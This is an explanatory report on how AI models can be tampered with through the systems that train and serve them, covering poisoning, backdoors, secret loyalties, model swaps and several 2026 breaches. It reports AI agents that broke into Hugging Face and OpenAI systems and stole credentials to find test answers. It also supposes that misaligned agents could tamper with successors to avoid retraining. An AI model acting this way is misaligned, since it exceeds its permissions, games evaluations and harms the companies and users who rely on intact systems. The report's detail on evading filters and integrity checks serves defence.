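# Tampering with AI models by compromising the systems that train them and hold their data

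## What counts as tampering with a model through its infrastructure?

Tampering with a model through its infrastructure means making a secret or unauthorised change to the model, to its training data, or to the systems that train and run it. An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists mainly of weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training program shows the model large amounts of data and adjusts the weights step by step until the model's predictions improve. Companies do this using many machines, accounts, programs and stored files. Someone who breaks into these, or who already works at the company, may be able to change what a model learns or replace its finished weights.

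*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) uses "tampering" in a different sense, to describe people downloading a model with public weights and altering their own copy, for instance by training it further. Those people know what they have done to the model. Tampering through infrastructure has a victim, a developer or user who keeps trusting the model without knowing that someone else has changed it.

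### From raw text to a running model

Most large AI companies keep the details of their training private. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published nearly all of these details for its Olmo 3 family of language models, which makes Olmo 3 a convenient example to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data, code and saved weights of every stage. The larger of the two models has 32 billion weights.

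The work starts with raw text from web pages, academic papers and code repositories. Programs collect it, convert it to plain text, clean it and remove duplicates. Ai2 ended up with 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and used a mix of about 6 trillion of them for the first stage of training. Anyone who can publish on the web can add to the raw text. Inside a company, the engineers who run the collection and the automated accounts their programs use can change the files and the filters. Outside firms that label or write data also add to the store. Afterwards, it is often hard to tell which version of a dataset a model was trained on. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) observe in a Google white paper, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, that cleaning, copying and extension can change a dataset without anyone giving it a new version number. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same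 but also different*, still rated version control as less mature for datasets than for code.

Pre-training, the longest stage, turns this text into weights. It runs on a cluster, a group of linked computers that share one job. Each computer is a node, and a worker is a machine or process that carries out one share of the job. Ai2's cluster had 1,024 H100 chips. Training on the first 5.5 trillion tokens took about 9.5 days on half of the chips, then 35 more days on all of them. Ai2 then did two shorter "midtraining" runs in parallel, each on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and merged the two sets of weights. Teaching the model to handle long documents took about one more day.

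The training program relies on code that other people wrote, called software dependencies. One example is PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. Dependencies have their own dependencies, and Chaudhuri and colleagues recall a flaw in a logging library, Log4j, that was as many as twelve layers down in some products. They also count datasets as a new class of dependency, since a model inherits faults from its data much as a program inherits them from a library.

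During the run, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. If a machine crashes, engineers restart from the latest checkpoint. Training then continues from whatever numbers the file holds, so a checkpoint is an input as well as a record. The training program's account, the engineers who start and restart runs, and the storage administrators can normally write these files. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that training tends to proceed in improvised steps with no central record, and that many libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a run in progress because starting over is so expensive.

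Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Post-training took about nine days, and for the first step alone Ai2 tried four settings in parallel, so people had to choose among several candidate checkpoints. The datasets are far smaller than in pre-training, and commercial developers keep most of theirs private. Other developers follow much the same sequence. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes the same stages in the same order, with a released checkpoint for each.

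The finished weights then go into storage, often a model hub (a repository from which other teams fetch models), and from there to the servers that answer users. Google (2025) notes that different teams, or even different companies, usually handle training a large model, adapting it to a task and using it in an application. Each handover adds people and software that can replace the weights file, including deployment engineers and their release tools.

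All these stores are protected mostly by credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that verify a user's identity to a computer. An intruder with an engineer's credential can do what the engineer can do. In the incident described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker ran code on a data-processing worker and then harvested credentials for the company's clusters. Legitimate access is also broad. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on attacks of this kind, points to junior researchers and engineers with hands-on access to data and weights, executives who can override security controls, and the AI coding agents that developers now use in their own research.

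### Hashes and signatures

Almost every proposal for protecting these files uses two tools from ordinary computer security. One is a hash, a short value that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change, even to a single weight, gives a different one. A company can record the hash of an approved checkpoint and later compare it with the hash of the file on its servers.

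Comparing a file's hash with a recorded one only helps if the recorded hash is genuine, and a digital signature lets users check this. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key approved this exact file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes signing models so that users can detect a changed copy. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a software library that signs models of any size and format.

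A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone signed it, but it is no evidence about what happened earlier. Google, which helped to build the library, says the method lets users trust a model if the training infrastructure was not compromised. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will sign the resulting model as usual.

### Theft, sabotage and subversion

Security specialists sort harms to computer systems by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it, integrity means keeping data and systems free from improper change, and availability means keeping them running when someone needs them. According to Banerjee and Aarne, stealing an AI model's weights violates confidentiality, planting a hidden behaviour in a model violates integrity, and flooding a data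 centre with traffic until it stops responding violates availability.

One definition of AI integrity is freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. Under this definition, even an authorized change can be tampering if it is secret. For example, a chief executive with formal authority over every system involved might order engineers to make a model favour the executive's own interests. This is tampering if the users, the board and the public do not know of the change.

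Theft copies a model without changing it, unlike the other two categories. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable, or more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne think developers would usually notice, since they measure performance all the time. In a shorter essay on the same subject, Banerjee is a little less sure, because some damage may show up in real work but not on benchmarks, and because a drop in a score isn't enough to identify its cause.

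Subversion makes the model serve someone else, and Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three forms of it. One is systematic bias, in which the model leans the same way whenever a subject comes up, for example towards one government's view of events. Evaluators can find this by asking many questions on sensitive topics, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and a bias is harder to remove than to find.

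A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain input or situation, called the trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound software for everyone except one government's contractors. Ordinary tests miss this behaviour unless they happen to include the trigger. Banerjee describes a trade-off for the attacker, in which a more common trigger affects more users but is also more likely to be found in testing.

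A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in a model to advance some person's or organisation's interests across many situations, without needing a trigger. The model has to work out for itself what would help its principal (the party it secretly serves) and when to keep quiet. Banerjee and Aarne therefore say that a secret loyalty differs from a backdoor mainly in the abilities the model needs, and that the attacker might poison the data in the same way for both. They judged that models at the time could not yet scheme like this on an attacker's behalf, but expected later ones to.

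In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) put backdoors and loyalties on one scale instead of using the trigger to separate them. The scale measures how wide a range of circumstances sets off the behaviour. At one end, a fixed trigger produces a fixed response, and at the other, the model works for its principal everywhere. In between is the "narrow" secret loyalty, which favours a particular principal but only under a private condition, such as the user holding certain views. Lamerton and Roger trained models of this kind, so evidence about these models bears only indirectly on the unconditional loyalty that worries Banerjee and Aarne most.

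An attacker can make most of these changes in more than one way. Data poisoning adds or alters training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. A model swap replaces the legitimate weights with a set the attacker prepared elsewhere, so no precaution taken with the training data protects against it.

### Why a changed model is hard to recognise

When someone edits source code, a colleague can review the change because version-control software shows the old line beside the new one. Specialists can even work out the logic of a compiled program. A model's weights can't be read this way. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that there are too many weights for anyone to predict from the numbers what the model will do, and that tests can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

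Training is also meant to change a model's weights. Two checkpoints from the same healthy run differ in a great many of them, so comparing the two shows only the expected changes. Hashes are little help at this stage, because each update produces new weights and there is no stable reference to check against, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. A developer who suspects tampering could in principle repeat the whole run and check whether it produces the same weights. But training is not normally deterministic, so the weights may differ even without tampering, and repeating a run is expensive. Olmo 3's first 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to final evaluation, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million in chip rental.

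Another difficulty with poisoned data is that the developer's own program computes the resulting weights as usual, on the approved machines. Nothing in the weights file shows that an attacker influenced them.

Cruder tampering is easier to detect. If an attacker sets many weights to zero, the developer can find the zeros. Adding random noise to the weights makes the loss, the standard measure of prediction error, jump above the values the developer logged at earlier checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne rank such attacks low for this reason, though Banerjee would not be surprised if rushed developers skipped the checks.

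A smooth loss curve is only weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong in training. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a programming error that gave about half the weights of a new model, SmolLM3, the wrong starting values. The loss curve "looked fine". The team grew suspicious only because test scores were lower than it expected from comparisons with saved checkpoints of an earlier model, and it restarted the run after a trillion tokens. This accidental error affected the test scores because it hurt general ability, which the tests measured. A backdoor that left general ability intact would not have lowered those scores.

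### Four borderline cases

An intruder who copies a model's weights without changing anything breaches confidentiality but not integrity. The model on the developer's servers has the same hash as before. The theft could still lead to tampering, because an account that can read the weights may also be able to overwrite them, and because the thief can take time to prepare an altered copy and then try to swap it in.

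A poisoned web page is harder to classify. Someone who posts manipulative text on their own site changes nothing that belongs to the developer. If the text ends up in the training data and shapes the model as the poster intended, Banerjee and Aarne count it as an attack on integrity. That seems right, but it is data poisoning without any intrusion. The attacker also can't be sure the page will be used, since the filters may drop it or the final training mix may leave it out. The attack involves infrastructure when the attacker breaks into the developer's systems to improve those odds. In the fictional scenario that opens their report, spies use stolen credentials to study a company's data filters and then publish material that will pass them. This should still count as tampering through infrastructure, even though the poison arrives from the public web and the spies need only read access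 to the filters.

The system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator places before every conversation with a model. An intruder who rewrites it changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, so a check of the weights' hash will still pass. Banerjee and Aarne mention this case alongside the model swap and note that a malicious prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights. Their definition of integrity includes the systems that serve a model, and on that reading the intruder has compromised the integrity of the service but not of the model. A rewritten prompt is the easiest of these changes to undo, because an engineer can read the prompt and compare it with the approved version. Open edits to the prompt by authorised staff are ordinary configuration.

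The last case is a bug that slows training. If someone plants it, the training code has lost its integrity, but the direct damage is to availability. The model arrives late, though it may be sound. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks out of their scope, while calling them quite plausible in a race between states. Their category of sabotage covers models that are slow or costly to run, but it doesn't include slow training runs. Innocent slowdowns are common enough that a deliberate one could pass for an accident. The SmolLM3 team expected at least 13,500 tokens a second and saw its speed drop repeatedly. jianyuh (2025), in *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note*, traces the drops first to storage and then to a data-loading component whose index kept growing during the run. A saboteur could cause the same drops by altering that component, and an investigator would have to check who changed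 the code, and when, to tell sabotage from an honest mistake.

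## Who might tamper with a model, and where could they do it?

Too few cases of tampering are known to show who the attackers usually are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as of February 2026 nobody had established that tampering was feasible in practice, and researchers disagreed about whether security measures would be enough to prevent it. Lists of likely attackers therefore rest on judgements about who has a motive and who could get access. Banerjee and Aarne's list, written for US policymakers, includes states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations, but leaves out financially motivated criminals.

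### Motives, access and deterrents

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. A state might want to weaken a rival's AI or gain an advantage in war, for example by planting a backdoor that makes a drone spare targets with a certain marking. Intelligence services have money, trained teams and zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's maker. They can break in over a network, recruit an employee, go through a supplier or trick staff into giving access. The main deterrent is the risk of exposure, which could bring sanctions or retaliation. Zero-days are also scarce, and a service may not want to use one up on a target of moderate importance.

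Banerjee gives two precedents. In Operation Merlin, the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the US and Israel, changed the operating parameters of Iranian centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Both operations depended on the victim continuing to trust something false, as tampering with a model would. Banerjee knows of no other successful cases, but suspects that the best operations never become public. Both operations were sabotage and did not make the victim's technology work for the attacker, so they are weaker precedents for backdoors and secret loyalties.

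Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders "moderately likely" attackers. A foreign intelligence service may have recruited them, or they may act from ideology or a grievance. They already have access and know where monitoring is weak. The law is the deterrent, but it has gaps. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that act covers an employee who subverted a model through access the employer had granted.

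Executives are less constrained by their own company's controls. They can override security rules, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence any internal review. Their motive would be power, especially if one company's AI suddenly pulled far ahead of the rest. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also lists company executives and hostile states among the parties a model might secretly serve. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence that company leaders can get away with serious deception for a time. Volkswagen is the closest parallel to a backdoor, because its diesel cars ran cleanly during emissions tests but not on the road. None of the three cases involved an AI model, and all three came to light.

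A misaligned AI agent is one that acquired goals in training that its developer did not intend. It might tamper with its successor's training to give the successor the same goals. An agent that does engineering work can have much the same access as an engineer. The 2026 policy memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* calls the risk from a model with privileged access "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a person. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists what a rogue agent or a rogue employee could corrupt, including synthetic training text, reinforcement learning environments, training code and the AI models that grade other models' answers. Banerjee and Aarne name retraining, modification and decommissioning as the consequences for an agent that gets caught. These may be poor deterrents, since an agent with goals to protect might tamper in order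 to avoid them.

Banerjee and Aarne doubted that the models of the time had the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to carry out such an attack. Part of this doubt is now out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models, during an evaluation, had used stolen credentials and zero-days to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. The incident shows that the models were able to break in, but not that they intended to change another model. Still, an agent that goes this far for a better score might interfere with training even if it has no long-term goal, because altering the program that grades it would also raise the score.

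Terrorist organisations might want a widely used model to favour their cause, or want military systems to fail. Banerjee and Aarne expect their small budgets and modest skills to limit them to crude poisoning of public data, which developers can catch more easily. They also risk military retaliation if they are foreign, or prosecution if they are domestic. Banerjee and Aarne think such groups are moderately likely to attempt an attack but less likely than a state to succeed. They also warn that AI hacking tools could let many moderately skilled groups attempt attacks that once required a state's resources.

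### Why criminals rank low

Banerjee and Aarne argue for leaving out criminals because ransomware, data theft and stealing weights all pay better than secretly changing a model, which takes more skill than the payoff justifies. They consider one scheme that might pay, in which an attacker buys shares and then biases the models that investment funds consult towards those shares. But nobody can predict how much the bias would affect trades, regulators look for unusual trading, and simpler financial crimes take less work.

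Recent events support this view of criminals' motives but also show that criminals can get access. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a financially motivated group broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. For some accounts, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks considers its breaches part of a larger wave in which criminals hijack companies' access to language models and resell it. Google's investigators saw some victims incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. A gang that can make that kind of money from resale has little reason to spend months on a backdoor.

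But developers shouldn't ignore criminals just because they rank low as tamperers. Greig also describes how some groups specialise in getting in and then hand the access to others who make money from it. If a state with its own motive to tamper bought that access, it wouldn't need to break in itself. Banerjee and Aarne themselves propose a first tier of defences meant to stop criminal syndicates as well as disgruntled employees. This broadly fits the low ranking, because the tier also covers the theft of weights, which they agree is worth a criminal's time.

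### From public data to the serving system

Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, sort threats by the component attacked (trained models, data, software, run-time environment or hardware) and by stage of development. Their survey, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, covers many kinds of AI, down to simple statistical models, and doesn't rank attackers. They argue that an attacker who already has access to the computers will often find an ordinary cyberattack more practical than the mathematically crafted inputs that the academic literature mostly covers. They therefore give more weight to software and hardware than Banerjee and Aarne, who concentrate on training data at the leading developers.

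Tampering with public data requires no access to the developer's systems, but the attacker has little control over the result. Even if the attacker's text gets past the filters, later training may undo its effect. The best-known attempt at something like this is Russia's Pravda network, which has about 150 websites and millions of articles in a form suited to AI crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. In a preliminary study that Banerjee cites, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the few references to Pravda sites were almost entirely on narrow topics with little reliable coverage. The researchers attributed these references to gaps in online information about those topics, and considered deliberate manipulation of training data less likely.

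An attacker usually needs an employee's access or a position at an outside data supplier to change private post-training data. With that access, the attacker can choose the poisoned examples more precisely, and less training remains to undo their effect. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web text, because they expect poison from the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. Ordinary users also have some influence over this stage, because some companies train on users' ratings of answers. Other training data is synthetic, meaning that a model wrote it. If that model is compromised, it can pass its hidden behaviour on to the models trained on that data.

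Data filters remove unwanted or suspicious text. An attacker who can read a filter's code can find out what it misses, and one who can change the code can let poisoned text through without touching the dataset. If the filter is itself a trained model, an attacker can also weaken it through its training data. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much a small loss of accuracy helps the attacker. They imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that a backdoor needs about 287,000 poisoned tokens to get past the filter, a figure from experiments on much smaller models. If the filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to supply about 287 million tokens. If it catches 99%, about 29 million are enough. A drop of less than one percentage point cuts the poison needed by a factor of ten, and a developer might easily mistake such a drop for normal variation.

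Training software includes the company's own code, which someone with an engineer's account can change, and outside libraries, which their maintainers can change without any contact with the company. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in late 2022 in which a malicious package disguised as a component of the PyTorch library collected usernames, system files and other data from the machines that installed it. Malicious code in the same position could also affect training. Smith and Ingram give the example of a preprocessing library that cuts text short or adds noise to images. The stored dataset would still match its recorded hash, because the change happens after the program reads the file.

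An attacker with write access to stored checkpoints can edit or replace the weights. If a run resumes from an altered checkpoint, further training may weaken the change. A model file can be dangerous even if its weights are sound, because some file formats can run code when a program opens them. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face in early 2024. Those files endangered the computers of people who downloaded them, which could include a developer's training machines.

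To tamper with the serving system, an attacker needs the access of a deployment engineer or of the tools that release new models. They can then replace the weights or the system prompt, and the change reaches users at once. Companies often compress a model before they serve it, by storing each weight less precisely, and Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which the compression itself triggered malicious behaviour. Tests of the uncompressed model could miss this. The compressed file also has a different hash, so approval of the original doesn't cover it. Smith and Ingram, unlike Banerjee and Aarne, include chips among the attack routes, since a malicious circuit could corrupt a model or leak information from it.

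### Poisoned data, edited weights and swapped models

Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned data as the main danger and direct changes to the weights as a lesser one, because these are easier to detect. This is true of zeroed weights and random noise, which damage the model indiscriminately and show up in the file or the loss curve.

The loss that developers log can miss subtle edits because it is an average over a large sample of text. Suppose an edit makes the model go wrong on one token in a million, and raises the loss on that token from 2 to 10. The average rises by 0.000008, which would be too small to distinguish from the loss curve's normal fluctuations. If the sample doesn't contain the input that the edit targets, the average might not change at all. Researchers have made narrowly targeted edits. Smith and Ingram cite work from 2023 that altered a face-recognition network so that it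 failed only on specific people, and work from 2024 that used editing to poison chosen concepts in language models.

A backdoor from poisoned data can also leave the loss curve smooth, so the curve is a poor reason for ranking one method above the other. There are two better reasons to rank poisoning as the greater concern. Many more people can attempt it, because poisoning public data requires no break-in, while a direct edit requires write access to the weights. Editing a stored checkpoint also makes it differ from the file the training program saved, so a company that recorded the file's hash when saving it, and compared the hash before using the file, would notice. Poisoned data causes no such mismatch. But the first reason doesn't apply to an intruder who already has write access, and the second fails at any company that skips the comparison, so direct edits deserve more concern than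 Banerjee and Aarne give them.

They do worry about model swaps, which they treat separately from other changes to the weights. The attacker can check that the replacement behaves normally before installing it, so there may be no zeros or jump in loss to reveal the swap. As a defence, Banerjee proposes a signed record of how the developer produced the model and regular comparison of the running weights against a reference hash. That comparison would also catch a subtle edit to a finished model. It would make more sense to class targeted edits with swaps and keep the low ranking for crude damage.

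### How theft can lead to tampering

A replacement model has to perform about as well as the original, or users and routine tests will expose it. Few organisations could train a leading model from scratch, but an attacker who steals the original's weights only has to alter them. The attacker still needs a way to replace the original with the altered copy.

A thief can also study the copy offline. Smith and Ingram contrast attackers who know a model's internal details with those who can only send it inputs and draw conclusions from its answers. Attackers with full knowledge can manipulate the model much more precisely. Because the experiments run on the thief's own computers, the developer can't log them, limit their number or notice a suspicious pattern.

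Stolen weights could also help with poisoning. Banerjee describes subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait. In one experiment, a preference for owls passed through lists of numbers. The effect depends on both models having the same base model, which is the model before later training. An outsider normally has no copy of a private base model, but a thief might. The thief would then have to get the company to train on the resulting data, which may be harder than stealing the weights.

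Attackers who steal a company's filter code can guess less about which poisoned public data will get through. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to keep their filters secret as well as protect them from tampering, for instance by having separate teams work on separate parts. They admit that this slows the work, may make the filters worse and gives unusual power to the few people who know the whole system.

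Stolen data may also contain credentials for other systems. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) relays an account from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to some of its storage, and the key gave access to records of coding sessions that contained working credentials. Those credentials led to a tampered extension in Cursor's add-on marketplace. The attacker altered an extension rather than a model, but a stolen credential with write access to a company's model storage would let an attacker alter the weights in the same way.

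## Which public breaches have reached AI data and training systems?

Intruders have repeatedly broken into systems that store AI training data or run AI workloads. In the best-documented cases, they mostly took credentials, data and computing time, and no victim has reported an altered model. Some victims checked far more than others, so the lack of such reports is more reassuring in some cases than in others.

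### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face's worker machines open and process the datasets that people upload to its public site. In July 2026, AI agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in this process and made the workers run the agents' commands. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 workers, took full control of at least one production machine and gained administrator-level access to a cluster connected to it. They went from one worker to deep access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

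While searching for the answers to OpenAI's hacking test, ExploitGym, the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage, internal network and messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some rows of private datasets, a private archive belonging to a security benchmark called CyberGym, and a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. In its first public statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face mentioned only a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still working out whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

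Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and it combined several signals that meant little separately into evidence of a compromise. The company then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the intruders had done and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. The intruders had moved through its clusters over a weekend, and the alert system in place at the time may have delayed its response. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

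Hugging Face did not at first know who was responsible, and it reported the attack to the police. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had begun investigating after an internal alert on 19 July, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, both adjusted for the test so that they were less likely to refuse to hack. Agents also gained administrator access in parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and replaced a cached software image. OpenAI found no sign that any workload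 had run the replacement.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents did change things when it helped them, so guessing at their motives can't replace checking the files.

### "No evidence of tampering" and "verified clean"

Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also said that its software supply chain, meaning its container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and published packages, "was verified clean".

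"No evidence of tampering" means that investigators looked for signs of a change and found none, so its reliability depends on how thorough the search was. A real change may leave no sign if the logs don't record every change or if an intruder can erase entries. Hugging Face had a detailed log and went through it systematically, which gives its statement some credibility, but it made the statement within days of the intrusion, before it had finished assessing the damage.

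"Verified clean" is a stronger claim, because it implies that someone checked the actual files. The usual way is to compare them with a trusted reference, such as a hash recorded before the break-in or a fresh build from source code known to be good. This can find a change that no log recorded, but it fails if the intruder has also corrupted the reference. Hugging Face did not describe its method, so outsiders can't judge how well it guarded against that.

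Hugging Face has a practical reason to give a weaker assurance about models and datasets than about its own images and packages. It builds the images and packages, so it can know what they should contain. Users upload the models and datasets and can change them at any time. The site keeps a history of changes, but a change that an intruder makes with a user's credential looks like the user's own. This could have happened in July. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the site, and shared the credentials with other agents. To rule out tampering through those accounts, someone would have to ask the owners which changes they had made.

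Both assurances are also limited in scope. The one about models and datasets covers only public ones, not the internal datasets that the intruders are known to have reached. The one about software covers the finished images and packages but not their source code, some of which the agents changed. According to OpenAI, they modified a private source repository on 13 July and opened a draft request to merge the change, which triggered an automated workflow that ran one of their commands. The request was closed and the branch deleted before any of the change reached a release. Hugging Face's software could therefore be clean, as the company said, even though intruders had briefly altered a copy of its source.

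The agents also wrote to public datasets. They used one to pass commands to the compromised workers and collect results, and others to store private data they had taken. Using a dataset for storage is different from poisoning training examples, but it shows that the agents could write to the site as well as read from it.

### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had read settings for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, and those settings contained keys and tokens for other services. David notes that by mid-November Fireworks had not explained how the intruder got the internal credentials.

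A second intrusion came through the outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised workload on them. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. In a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, a person familiar with the matter said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks linked the first intrusion to a criminal group but gave no details about who was behind the second.

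A company can manage its own passwords well and still be exposed if someone takes over the service that hosts its machines. Fireworks has not said what the unauthorised workload did. Anyone who can run programs on a development machine may be able to change files there as well as read them, depending on the programs' permissions.

In its first bulletin, on 9 October, Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets or training data. It then brought in Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. On 9 November it reported that the intruder had reached billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. "Incomplete" could mean that the models were still in training, as 杨 understands it, or that the intruder got only parts of the files.

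Within a month of reporting "no evidence" of access, investigators found that there had been access. The first bulletin was not necessarily careless, since investigators can only report what they have found so far. But this is a good reason to treat any early "no evidence" statement, including Hugging Face's, as provisional.

In their coverage of Fireworks' bulletins, Greig and 杨 describe what the intruder could see and take. They mention no altered datasets or weights, and no check for alterations. Fireworks took some steps that would make tampering harder. It temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for training and for large batches of requests, and it moved some training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection. These steps protect later jobs, but a customer who had a dataset or a half-trained model on Fireworks in October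 would need to compare it with a copy kept elsewhere to check for tampering.

Three customers have traced incidents to Fireworks, although David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. At Uber, one of the three, an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials on 7 October to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor. Uber's alerts never went off, and it cut the connection on 9 October, after the vendor warned it. A login with valid credentials can look like ordinary work, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nobody got in.

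The note-taking company Notion also had to revise its first assessment. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks contacted it on 2 November about a small set of stolen data, which turned out to be synthetic test data with no customer information. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customer data. The final dataset, which Fireworks confirmed on 8 November, included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were involved, and most of the transcripts had no label linking them to a user or workspace.

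### The altered Cursor extension

Cursor is the only one of the three customers known to have found tampering. The attacker changed an extension, a small program that adds features to Cursor's coding tool. The short version is that a key stolen from Fireworks led to the tampered extension, but Cursor's own account includes more steps.

According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, the shared storage that the key opened held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was allowed to use for training models. The key only permitted reading, so the attacker could not have used it to poison the records. This restriction is better evidence against tampering than a search that finds nothing, because it doesn't depend on the logs, but it applies only to this key and this storage area.

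The attacker used the credentials left in a few of the records to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, and found more data there, including another credential. That credential gave the attacker write access to the cache that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor says its monitoring detected the unauthorised activity, but does not say when.

On 29 October the attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache. They were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. Cursor's *Security notice*, issued the same day, explains that the added code was meant to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's computer. On most machines this failed because the code contained errors and lacked administrator rights, but the code still sent details of the machine to the attacker and left the attacker's access key behind.

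Press coverage agrees with Cursor on the main points. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, adds a statement from Microsoft that its own extension marketplace and the official package were unaffected, and that Anthropic's systems had not been compromised. Cursor says that Open VSX, which supplies its marketplace's extensions, never carried the malicious code. The attacker altered only the copy that Cursor distributed under the extension's genuine name, so inspecting Anthropic's original would have found nothing wrong. Inspecting a developer's original model would also find nothing wrong if someone had altered only the copy on a download server after the developer approved the model.

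Cursor also had to correct an early assurance. On 29 October it named one affected version, 2.1.313, and had no evidence that others were affected, but it later added version 2.1.312. In its first notice, the company said it had audited access and confirmed that nobody had tampered with other extensions. By 13 November it had validated that every other extension was authentic and had rebuilt the marketplace. Checking each extension against its original is stronger than auditing access, because it should find a change that the access records don't show.

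### Ray clusters, LiteLLM and Mercor

In the ShadowRay campaigns, attackers got into the kind of system companies use to train models. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across a cluster of many machines. Its interface for submitting jobs required no password, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run programs on the cluster. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, considered this a design decision because users were supposed to keep their clusters on private networks. Many users left them open to the internet.

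The security firm Oligo made the first campaign public in March 2024 and traced it back to September 2023. The attackers could read credentials and, on some clusters, models and datasets, but they mainly installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo warned that the same access would let someone corrupt a model during training, but did not report that anyone had done so. In November 2025 it described a second campaign, in which malicious software spread from cluster to cluster, again largely for mining. It also reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet.

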